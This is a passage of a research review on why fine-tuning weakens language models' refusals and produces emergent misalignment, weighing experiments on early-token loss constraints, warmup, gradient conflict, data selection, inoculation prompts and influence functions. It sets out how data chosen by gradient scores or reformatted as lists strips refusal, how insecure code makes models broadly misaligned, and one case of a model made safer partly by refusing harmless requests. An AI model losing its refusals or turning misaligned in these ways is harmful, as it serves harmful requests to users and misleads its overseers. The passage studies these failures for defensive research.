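| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary loss | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, constrained |
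|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The constraint protected both models against harmful data. Harmless data did Gemma almost no damage even without the constraint, so Gemma's low rates in the last three rows are not evidence that the constraint works. They also don't show that Gemma's refusal is sturdier than Llama's, because Llama's learning rate was four times as high. Gemma still learned its tasks at the lower learning rate. For example, its mathematics score rose from 28.5% to 63.3% with the ordinary loss.

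### Early tokens or less learning?

The constraint reduces the weight of some tokens, so it might protect refusal by making the model learn less. Task performance is some evidence against this. With the constraint, Llama kept 94% of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning produced on summaries and 99% on database queries, though only 73% on mathematics. There is no such check for the harmful examples, because the task they teach is giving harmful answers. A possible check would be to give the constrained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer. If it continued harmfully much more often than the original model, which did so 42.1% of the time, it would have learned from the later tokens despite the constraint on the early ones.

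The researchers also varied the strength of the constraint by position in Llama:

| Strength of the constraint | ASR after harmful examples | Summary score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on all tokens | 86.2% | 51.7% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 and 2 on the first five, 0.1 on the rest | 4.6% | 50.1% | 37.4% |
| 0.5 on all tokens | 7.2% | 49.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 on all tokens | 0.5% | 42.5% | 2.1% |

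The first two rows differ only in how strongly the loss constrains the first five tokens, and the ASR differs by more than 80 points. A strong constraint on those tokens is therefore enough to protect refusal. The experiment doesn't show that the constraint has to be on those tokens, because no run constrained the first five weakly and the rest strongly.

That missing run would need careful matching. Later tokens are mostly easy to predict, and a token that already has a probability of 0.9 can become at most 1.11 times as probable. Even at a constraint strength of 2, its weight would stay close to 0.9 or higher. Constraining five later tokens would therefore remove very little learning, so a breakdown in refusal would not be surprising.

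A matched control should constrain enough later tokens to reduce learning by the same amount as constraining the first five does. One way to match the two runs is by how far the parameters end up from where they started. If later tokens are too predictable for this to work, a lower learning rate for all tokens could produce the same distance. If refusal survives only when the first five tokens are constrained, those tokens matter in particular, but if it survives under every condition, the better explanation is that the model learned less.

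Even the first result wouldn't show that large gradients cause the failure. The constraint leaves the first gradient unchanged and limits how far the openings can shift afterwards. It therefore tests whether refusal breaks down through a change in the opening, but not why the opening changes. Such a breakdown is plausible for a model that begins nearly all its refusals with the same few words.

### A second difference between the runs

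The constrained runs differed from the ordinary ones in another way. Because the constraint has no effect on the first step, Qi, Panda and colleagues added warmup, meaning that the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps. The ordinary runs started at the full rate. To separate the two changes, the researchers later tested each on its own in Llama:

| Fine-tuning data | Neither | Warmup only | Constraint only | Both |
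|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

They conclude that most of the improvement comes from the constraint. This is right for the harmful examples, where warmup alone did nothing. But on the summaries, the constraint alone did nothing, and warmup alone did almost as well as both together. On the obedience data the two changes interact, lowering the ASR by 35 and 10 points separately but by 71 together.

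For harmless data, warmup is the more informative experiment. Training on the summaries took more than 600 steps, and ten steps of warmup remove only about five steps' worth of learning. The summary score was 51.9% with warmup and 51.7% without it. Less learning overall therefore can't explain why refusal survived. Most of the damage also came early in a run without warmup, where the ASR was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end.

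Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these steps were harmful because the gradients on the first tokens were large. The aligned model is likely to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in the dataset start straight away. But they trained with AdamW, which on its first step moves nearly every parameter by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. Large gradients on the first tokens can still dominate the direction of that step, but they can't make it longer. Warmup also shortens the steps for all tokens alike. The result is good evidence that full-sized early steps damage refusal even when the training data is harmless, but it doesn't show much about which tokens are responsible.

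### Is the damage inherent in fine-tuning?

If ten gentler steps can save most of a model's refusals, learning a new task doesn't have to cause this damage. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested this more widely in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of batches per gradient step, and added passes over the data where smaller steps slowed learning. The model gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of 520 harmful requests with the usual settings and 4.6% with the best settings. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and following instructions, was 4.46 with the usual settings and 4.89 with the best.

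The claim that loss of refusal is inherent in fine-tuning cannot explain this difference. The model and data were the same and task performance was similar, so neither the data nor learning the task made the higher rate inevitable. In Lipton's terms, the settings explain why the rate was 16% rather than 5%, but they don't explain the remaining 5%. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the weaker claim that fine-tuning always reduces refusal somewhat.

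More damage remained in other models and on harder tests. The best settings reduced the rate from 63.5% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% in Phi-3. On WildJailbreak, which disguises its harmful requests, Llama's rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The tables don't list the models' rates before fine-tuning, so part of the remaining rates may predate it. The best-tuned Llama also scored lower on harmless requests that resemble attacks, at 74.8% instead of 80.5%, so it may have become safer partly by being more reluctant to answer.

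The measurements are somewhat rough. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained a phrase from a list, such as "I cannot" or "illegal", but a harmful answer can also contain these phrases. When GPT-4o graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5, the average moved in the same direction, falling from 1.59 to 1.34. The MT-Bench score for the usual settings is 3.88 in one comparison and 4.46 in another, so a half-point difference in performance may mean little.

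Choosing the best of many runs also exaggerates the benefit. Suppose that 20 settings all had a true rate of 10% and that results varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the 20 results would average about 4.4%. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because better settings helped on three datasets and in several models. But rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds would give a fairer estimate.

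Kim and colleagues think that large or noisy training steps push the model out of a "safety basin", a region of parameter space in which it keeps refusing. To support this, they added random noise to a model's parameters without any training. At a certain noise level refusal disappeared, while general performance declined only slowly. This shows that refusal can be more fragile than other abilities, but fine-tuning may not break refusal in the same way, since it moves the parameters in particular directions and random noise doesn't.

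The data also matter when the training settings stay the same. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset, left the ASR at 0%, while about the same number from Dolly raised it to 16%. A full explanation also has to account for this difference, which step size alone cannot explain.

### Does the route matter if the loss is the same?

The evidence so far suggests that emergent misalignment depends on how well the model has learned the bad data, not on the route it took during training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss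 and a better alignment score. A large gap within such a pair would mean the schedule had led the model to a less misaligned way of fitting the same data.

On the 24 questions from the original research on emergent misalignment, the largest gap was 16 or 17 points out of 100, depending on the score used. It was only about 4 points on 200 everyday questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics, so the large gap on the small test was probably noise. Using the largest gap is a cautious way to look for an effect, because the largest of many noisy gaps tends to overstate the true one. On the 320 questions, training loss and alignment scores had a correlation of up to 0.84, so the runs that had learned the bad advice best were generally the most misaligned.

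Differences between the experiments could explain why this result seems to conflict with the effect of warmup on Llama. Every schedule that Zhang and colleagues tried included at least five steps of warmup, so they never tested the abrupt start that caused the damage in Llama. They also trained adapters instead of the whole model. Many of their schedules produced nearly identical loss curves, so training varied too little among them to show much effect.

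The data may matter more than any of this. In Llama, warmup helped on harmless data, where losing refusal is a side effect that gentler training might avoid. It didn't help on harmful examples, which train the model to comply. Risky financial advice is more like the harmful examples, since the advice itself is bad. A schedule may therefore prevent side effects but not behavior that the examples directly train. This is a guess from a few datasets, and running the same schedules on harmless and harmful data in one model would test it.

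### How many runs are enough?

A difference between two runs may also be due to their random seeds, which set things like the order of the training examples. To separate this variation from the randomness of the answers, Fraser and colleagues tested each model once with random sampling and once at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Any differences between models at zero must come from training. Harmfulness rose in every group of five seeds, so whether fine-tuning did damage didn't depend on the seed. The seed did affect smaller comparisons, and Fraser and colleagues note that someone who trained only one model might have drawn a different conclusion about the effect of temperature.

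The number of runs needed depends on how large the effect is compared with this variation. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the ASR between runs that differ only in their seed, and let $\delta$ be the difference that researchers want to detect. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of finding a real effect (80% power), the number of runs in each condition is about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

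With a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 16 runs per condition. A 20-point effect takes about 4, because doubling the effect divides the number by four. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same runs, they need 17 runs per condition for the 10-point effect and 6 for the 20-point effect.

The standard deviation is smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest run. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, five seeds ranged from 73% to 82%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, three runs per condition would be about enough to detect a 10-point effect. The fall from 88.9% to 4.6% in Llama is far too large for differences between seeds to explain, but the difference between 3.8% and 3.2% on summaries is no reason to think that the constraint adds anything to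 warmup.

More test questions cannot replace more runs. With 330 requests and an ASR near 50%, the choice of requests and the sampling of answers add a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, eliminating that error would only reduce the total spread from 10.4 to 10 points. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark's error estimates leave out the variation between training runs, because repeating its 104 combinations with other seeds would have taken too many resources.

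Repeating fine-tuning with different seeds shows only part of the variation between models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets. They gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, then sent all 150 resulting models requests written to get past refusal. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models complied, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the last could be anywhere from 11% to 37%. Still, fine-tuning one copy of Llama with 16 seeds only shows how that copy responds, and a model from another pretraining run on the same data might behave differently.

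Using the same seed in both conditions can reduce the number of runs needed. If the results of paired runs correlate at 0.5, detecting a 10-point effect takes 8 pairs instead of 16 runs per condition. But a shared seed doesn't guarantee that the runs stay similar. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run from the same seed on different hardware, the new model barely agreed more with the original about which requests worked than a model with a different seed did. Fine-tuning is much shorter and may diverge less, so researchers should measure the correlation before relying on it.

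### From remedy to cause

Even if enough runs show beyond doubt that a change in training preserves refusal, the change may not have removed the original cause of the failure. A dehumidifier dries a damp room whether the water comes from a leaking pipe or from cooking. In the same way, almost anything that shrinks the fine-tuning updates is likely to protect refusal to some extent, whatever was wrong with them.

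Kim and colleagues' comparisons for Llama on Dolly illustrate the problem:

| Change to the training | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 9.6% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 4.8% |
| Better learning rate, batch size and steps | 4.6% |
| Training small adapters (LoRA) | 3.7% |
| Averaging the parameters with earlier ones | 2.5% |
| Removing gradient conflict with safety examples | 0.6% |

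The results don't favour any one of the four possible causes (gradient spikes, a missing reminder of safety, a high learning rate and gradient conflict) over the others. Someone who had tried only one of the changes might have concluded that the cause it targets was the right one. Mixing in safety examples may even work without removing the cause, by teaching the model to refuse again as fast as the other data make it stop.

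A remedy's success supports an explanation less if rival explanations also predicted it. Suppose it seems equally likely at first that a failure came from changes to the first five tokens or from too much movement of the parameters overall. If limiting changes to those tokens has a 95% chance of working under the first explanation and a 90% chance under the second, success raises the probability of the first from 50% to only 51%.

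The matched control on later tokens is much more informative about the cause than the successful constraint, even if it proves useless as a defence. Suppose the control has a 10% chance of protecting refusal under the first explanation and an 80% chance under the second. If it fails to protect refusal, the probability of the first explanation rises from 50% to 82%.

A remedy can also work for a reason its designers didn't intend. Rao and colleagues, for instance, at first seemed to have found a quick cure for emergent misalignment, but its effect was largely due to answer length. Or a remedy may block only one of several routes to misalignment, as in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), where misalignment returned with longer training even though the constraint on the model's internal features was still in place.

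A failed remedy doesn't rule out a suspected cause either. Warmup made no difference to Llama's final ASR after training on harmful examples, but large early steps may still have caused the rapid failure in the ordinary run. The harmful examples kept pushing the model towards compliance for 25 passes, so the run with warmup could have failed more slowly and still reached the same ASR. Measuring the ASR every few steps in both runs would show whether warmup delayed the failure or had no effect.

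## What do experiments that change the data show?

To explain why Dolly weakens refusal and ORCA does not, researchers need a counterfactual data experiment, in which they repeat a training run, changing one property of the data and keeping the procedure the same.

Many researchers think that harmless data damage a model's refusals through gradient conflict, and that some examples do much more damage than others. If they are right, researchers should be able to find those examples from their gradients before training, and a model trained without them should keep refusing harmful requests.

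### What one training step does to another example

Suppose a model takes one step of plain gradient descent on an example $z$, which moves its parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$. For a small step, the loss on a different example $z'$ changes almost linearly:

$$L(z';\theta')\approx L(z';\theta)+\nabla_\theta L(z';\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

Substituting the step gives

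$$L(z';\theta)-L(z';\theta')\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z';\theta)$$

Training on $z$ therefore lowers the loss on $z'$ in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. If the gradients have lengths 2 and 5 and a cosine of 0.05, their inner product is 0.5, and one training step on $z$ with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on $z'$ by 0.005. With a cosine of −0.05, the loss rises by the same amount. Training on a recipe can thus make a harmful answer slightly more probable, even though the two texts are unrelated.

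He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this estimate to choose training data. They removed harmful and safety-related examples from Alpaca and Dolly, then computed each remaining example's gradient on the first ten tokens of its answer. They compared it with the average gradient on ten harmful requests, once with harmful answers and once with refusals:

$$\text{score}(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

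Here each $g$ is a normalised gradient, because raw gradients favoured short answers.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples produced an average attack success rate of 66.5% over five seeds, compared with 13.0% for random sets of 100 and 65.8% for 100 openly harmful examples. The 100 lowest-scoring examples produced a rate of 3.8%. All these runs used the same number of examples and passes through the data, so the number of training steps cannot explain the differences.

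### The examples that should have been safest

The score worked only with both sets of reference gradients. When He and colleagues ranked examples by their similarity to harmful answers alone, the lowest-ranked examples did as much damage as the highest-ranked on Alpaca, and far more on Dolly:

| Reference gradients | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
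| Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Harmful answers and refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

He and colleagues found this surprising and suspected a confounder. The derivation above suggests another explanation. Whether a model complies depends on how probable the harmful answer is compared with the refusal, and one step changes the logarithm of that ratio by about

$$\eta\,\big[g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}\big]$$

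if the gradients are not normalised. Similarity to harmful answers is only the first term. Suppose a step lowers the log-probability of the harmful answer by 0.1 and that of the refusal by 0.4. The harmful-only ranking would count this example among the safest, but the odds of the harmful answer over the refusal rise by 35%. Measuring how strongly the lowest-ranked examples conflict with refusals would show whether this is what happened.

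The anomaly therefore counts against the idea that harmless data are dangerous because their gradients resemble those of harmful data, but not against conflict with refusals as an explanation. But He and colleagues added the refusals to correct a ranking that had failed, so success on the same two datasets is weaker evidence than a correct forecast on new ones would be. The corrected rule is the Bi-Anchor method, which later ranked the groups correctly for Llama but not for Qwen. Even on Dolly, its lowest-scoring examples did more damage than random ones (17.5% compared with 8.2%), though results varied a lot between seeds.

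### Lists and mathematics

Many of the dangerous examples were visibly similar. Of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca requests, 45 asked for a list. When He and colleagues used hate speech for the harmful reference answers, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions. The gradients might therefore have been detecting only a format.

To test this, they chose examples by keywords such as "Calculate" instead of by gradient. Training on 100 randomly chosen lists gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 39.4%, and training on 100 mathematics examples gave 56.3%. When they rewrote the answers in randomly chosen examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, the ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%.

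The rewriting experiment is the most informative of these because it changes the layout of the answers but keeps the requests and most of the information the same. Layout is therefore a cause of lost refusal in this model. A plausible reason, which He and colleagues also suggest, is that starting an answer with "1." rules out starting it with a refusal such as "I cannot".

The rewritten lists did more damage than the natural ones. Someone who asks for five tips expects a numbered answer, so natural lists may teach the model to number its answers only when that is appropriate. The rewritten answers start with "1." whatever the request was, which may teach the model to start every answer that way. This explanation is a guess, because the two sets also differed in subject.

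The score detects more than format. It still separated the problems in GSM8K, which are all school mathematics. Training on the 100 highest-scoring problems gave an ASR of 53.4%, compared with 41.0% for a random 100 and 19.4% for the 100 lowest-scoring. Accuracy on new problems was 21.0%, 21.0% and 19.2%, so the model had learned the task about equally well each time.

### Is gradient conflict necessary?

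Guo and colleagues tested whether avoiding conflict would preserve refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two versions of it with extra safety training, on 100 Alpaca examples that ranked lowest for conflict. They used two ranking methods and compared both with the same random selections:

| Starting model | ASR before | Random examples | Low conflict, first method | Low conflict, second method |
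|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

In the ordinary model, the low-conflict runs raised the ASR by 46.5 points, while random examples raised it by 70. Avoiding conflict by the first method therefore prevented about a third of the damage. More conflict generally makes the outcome worse, but a model can lose refusal without much of it.

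Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning drift is enough to break refusal, and they locate the damage in the network's last layers. But in their test of conflict, some of the supposedly low-conflict examples may have conflicted strongly with refusals. They describe the first method as ranking examples by similarity to harmful answers, and they don't mention refusals. This kind of ranking failed on Llama-2, where the lowest-ranked examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%.

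The rankings also describe the examples before training, and conflict can develop later. Let $g_k$ be the gradient at step $k$ and $s_k$ the gradient of the loss on a set of refusals at that step. Over a whole run of plain gradient descent, that loss changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{refusal}}\approx-\eta\sum_k g_k\cdot s_k$$

plus terms that depend on curvature and matter more when the steps are large. With small enough steps, refusals can become less probable only if some of the steps conflict with them. In that sense conflict is close to necessary by arithmetic, and no choice of examples could show otherwise. What Guo and colleagues' experiment can refute is the narrower claim that refusal breaks only when the dataset contains examples that stand out for conflict at the start.

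The results are also hard to compare with those of He and colleagues. Both teams used 100 examples, five passes, the same learning rate and the same batch size. But the models, test requests and judges differed, and random examples gave 76.2% in one study and 13.0% in the other. Starting from 76.2%, no set of examples could add more than about 24 points, so a high-conflict set could not have beaten random examples by as much as it did in Llama-2. The comparison in Guo and colleagues doesn't include a high-conflict set.

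A high baseline can also make a reduction look larger in percentage points. Choosing the lowest-scoring examples cut the ASR by 9 points in Llama-2, from 13.0% to 3.8%, and by 23.5 points in Llama-3.1. But the odds of a successful attack fell by a factor of 3.8 in Llama-2 and 2.9 in Llama-3.1. Selection may therefore have had a similar effect in both models, with Llama-3.1 much more fragile to begin with.

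Guo and colleagues used two seeds. If their runs varied as much as the random selections in Llama-2 did, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, the difference between two averages of two runs would also have a standard error of about 8.6 points. Chance could then easily explain the second method's 9.5-point gap in the first row, or the reversal in the last row. But chance is a poor explanation of why every low-conflict set raised the ASR by more than 45 points.

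### The same code for a different request

In emergent misalignment the training data are bad, and the best-known data experiment tests which of their features matter. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the datasets that Betley and colleagues built for this experiment. In the educational dataset, the answers contain the same insecure code as in the original, but the users ask for it and give a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. This dataset did not make models broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

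This control is unusually well matched because the answers are identical. Neither code style nor answer length, which at first misled Rao and colleagues, can explain the contrast. The secure-code control is less closely matched. Dubiński and colleagues write that the secure code answers the same requests as the insecure code, but Domingues and colleagues write that it shares only the subject and format. For nearly all their other datasets, Domingues and colleagues built controls with the same prompts. Across 104 control models, the average shift towards misbehaviour was −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers.

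The educational comparison shows that the request is the cause, but the educational requests differ from the others in several ways: they contain extra text, ask for flaws explicitly and give a good reason. Betley and colleagues favoured an explanation based on intention, in which the educational requests mean the model no longer has to assume that the assistant is malicious.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that help separate these differences. They added a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, to every insecure-code example during training and left it out during testing. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, as did a prompt explaining that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors. A placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors did not help.

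Extra text alone is therefore not enough, and the prompt doesn't need to give a good reason for the bad code, since a malicious assistant has none. Both effective prompts make bad code less surprising. Tan and colleagues suggest that training puts less pressure on a model to change its general behavior when the model already expects the bad answer. If the educational requests work the same way, how well a request accounts for the answer matters more than whether its purpose is innocent.

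The contrast also depends on how researchers test the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data with seven seeds. Almost none of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 7.1% were when the same questions were wrapped in a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. In GPT-4.1, the educational requests therefore partly determined when the model misbehaved, instead of preventing it from learning to misbehave. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

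Mixing in harmless data can hide misalignment in the same way. When GPT-4o was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. That share rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. A team that used only the standard questions would have concluded that adding 10% harmless data prevents misalignment.

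The educational contrast also does not appear in every model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and on educational code. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after insecure code and between 4.5% and 8.0% after educational code, so educational code led to, if anything, more misalignment.

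### Data that a theory picks out

In the experiments so far, researchers either ranked examples with a general-purpose estimate or built a contrast by hand. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, instead derived from a theory of one particular failure which examples should cause it. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of alignment training in which each request comes with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. The loss rewards the model for making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one. It doesn't require the preferred answer to become more probable overall:

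| | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After training | 40% | 5% | 55% |

In this invented example, the preferred answer goes from twice as probable as the dispreferred one to eight times as probable, so the loss falls. But most of the probability moves to answers that nobody chose. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more probable.

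Their theory attributes displacement to similarity between the two answers. At each token, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. If two answers have similar embeddings, a gradient step that makes one less probable drags the other down too. From an analysis of very small steps, they derived the score

$$\text{CHES}=h^+\!\cdot h^--\|h^+\|^2$$

where $h^+$ is the sum of the embeddings over the preferred answer and $h^-$ the same for the dispreferred one. If both sums have length 1, the score is 0 when they point the same way and −1 when they are at right angles. A higher score predicts more displacement.

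The derivation assumes that training can adjust each embedding freely, which it can't, so the prediction needed testing. Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 examples from five points in the score's range and trained a separate model on each. The higher a group's score, the further the preferred answers fell in probability, without exception in any of the models. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

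They then used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the models had written themselves. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, which is the situation in which the theory predicts this failure. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the training aimed only at refusal. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of examples with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rates rose.

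Removing 95% of the data also removes most of what the model could learn, so training on a random 5% would be a useful control. But less training could explain only a smaller fall in refusals, and here refusals increased. Razin and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and adding a term to the loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. This prevented the fall in refusals too. The theory predicts that both remedies should reduce displacement. Because one changes the data and the other changes the loss, the two results together are better evidence that displacement is the cause than either would be alone.

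### Influence estimates and retraining

Few failures have a theory this specific. Influence functions offer a general way to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the influence of an example $z$ as

$$\mathcal I(z,\phi)=-\nabla_\theta\phi(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$$

where $\phi$ is a number that measures the behaviour and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The formula estimates what would happen if $z$ counted slightly more in training and the model settled at the new minimum of the loss. In a direction where the loss curves 100 times as steeply, the same gradient shifts that minimum only a hundredth as far. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally curved, leaves the inner product of two gradients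 from the earlier derivation, apart from the sign.

The estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change to the data is tiny. Fine-tuning often stops well before a minimum, and researchers usually want to know the effect of removing hundreds of examples at once. That effect may also differ from the sum of the examples' individual influences. If a model can learn the same thing from any of 50 examples, removing one changes almost nothing, but removing all 50 could change a lot. Researchers therefore check the estimates by removing the flagged examples and training again.

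Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this for emergent misalignment. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and estimated how much each contributed to misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Then they removed a fifth of the data in different ways, with 12 training runs for each:

| Removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 45% |
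| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The results don't reflect a shorter run, since repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps the same made almost no difference. The estimates also held up when Paulo and colleagues computed them from only half of the test questions. They also split the data into ten groups by influence and trained on each separately. The top group produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group about 20 points less.

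These experiments confirm that some examples matter more than others, but not that the flagged examples are the cause of the misalignment. A model trained without the most influential fifth of the examples still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Models trained only on low-influence examples also became misaligned. However, they gave bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%, so the influence estimates may partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task.

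Paulo and colleagues could not find out why the influential examples matter. These examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting for those qualities had a weaker effect than selecting by influence. An example's influence also depends on the model, so the text alone can't explain it. For career and educational advice, influence estimates from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while estimates from two seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

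Different estimates of which training examples matter can also pass the same retraining test. Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary influence functions with a version that measures influence on an "evil" direction in the model's activations. Removing the examples that either method ranked highest reduced misbehaviour, but the two methods' scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most datasets. A successful retraining test therefore supports a method's ranking but doesn't show that the method found why those examples matter.

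### From the data to the failure

Data experiments are often cleaner than gradient experiments because researchers can change text directly, which they can't do with a gradient. But changing the data also changes everything that follows from it in training. For example, rewriting answers as lists alters the gradients, the final parameters and how the model opens its answers, and the attack success rate (ASR) alone doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

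Measuring the gradients as well may not settle this. Nadaf calculated how much the first optimiser step on the insecure and educational datasets would favour misaligned answers over aligned ones. The code was the same in both datasets, but the requests for it differed. The step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the step on educational code did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect that both datasets shared, and a step on harmless chat pointed more towards misaligned answers than the step on insecure code did. After 375 steps, the model trained on insecure code was no more misaligned than the model trained on educational code, so the request had changed the gradient without producing the expected difference in behaviour.

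Framing can also matter without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* put eight harmful examples into a model's prompt, either as demonstrations of an assistant's answers or as documents with the same content. With financial examples, about 32% of scored answers were misaligned after the demonstrations and about 1% after the documents. Results for sports were similar. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so the model could already respond to the framing. Fine-tuning on insecure code may strengthen a response of this kind instead of creating a new one, and the educational contrast is consistent with both possibilities.

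To narrow down how training on lists causes the damage, researchers could train on the rewritten answers but leave the first five tokens out of the loss, so that the model never learns to begin with "1.". If the ASR fell from 55.5% to nearly 13%, and leaving out five later tokens instead had no such effect, most of the damage would come from the openings. If the ASR stayed near 55%, the damage would have to come from the rest of the answer. Neither result would show which components of the network changed.

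## What does removing or restoring an internal component show?

Researchers can find out which components of a network matter by changing its activations directly. In a finished model, this tests whether the internal state causes the behaviour, and during training it can also test how training produced that state.

### Four kinds of intervention

Most of these experiments act on the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its output to it. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list for the latest token into probabilities for the next token.

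In activation patching, researchers run one model on a request and save one of its activations. They then run a second model on the same request, replace the matching activation with the saved one, and let the computation continue. Suppose a model stops refusing a request after fine-tuning. Researchers can patch an activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tuned model then refuses again, the failure depended on the change in that activation. Patching from the fine-tuned model into the original tests whether the change is enough to cause the failure.

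To remove a direction, researchers subtract whatever part of the residual stream $h$ lies along it. To steer, they add a fixed amount of it. If $u$ is the direction, with length 1, the two operations are

$$h_{\text{removed}}=h-(u\cdot h)\,u,\qquad h_{\text{steered}}=h+\alpha u$$

Removing several directions at once removes the subspace they span. Removal tests whether a behaviour depends on a direction, and steering tests whether the direction can produce it.

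Pruning deletes a neuron, an attention head or some of the parameters, usually by setting them to zero. It can show that a component matters. But fine-tuning seldom sets a component to zero, so pruning doesn't reproduce what training did.

### Is the damage in the last layer?

Guo and colleagues think that a model fine-tuned on harmless data still recognises harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads to refusal. They locate the fault in the last layers, and their evidence includes curvature measurements and a patching experiment.

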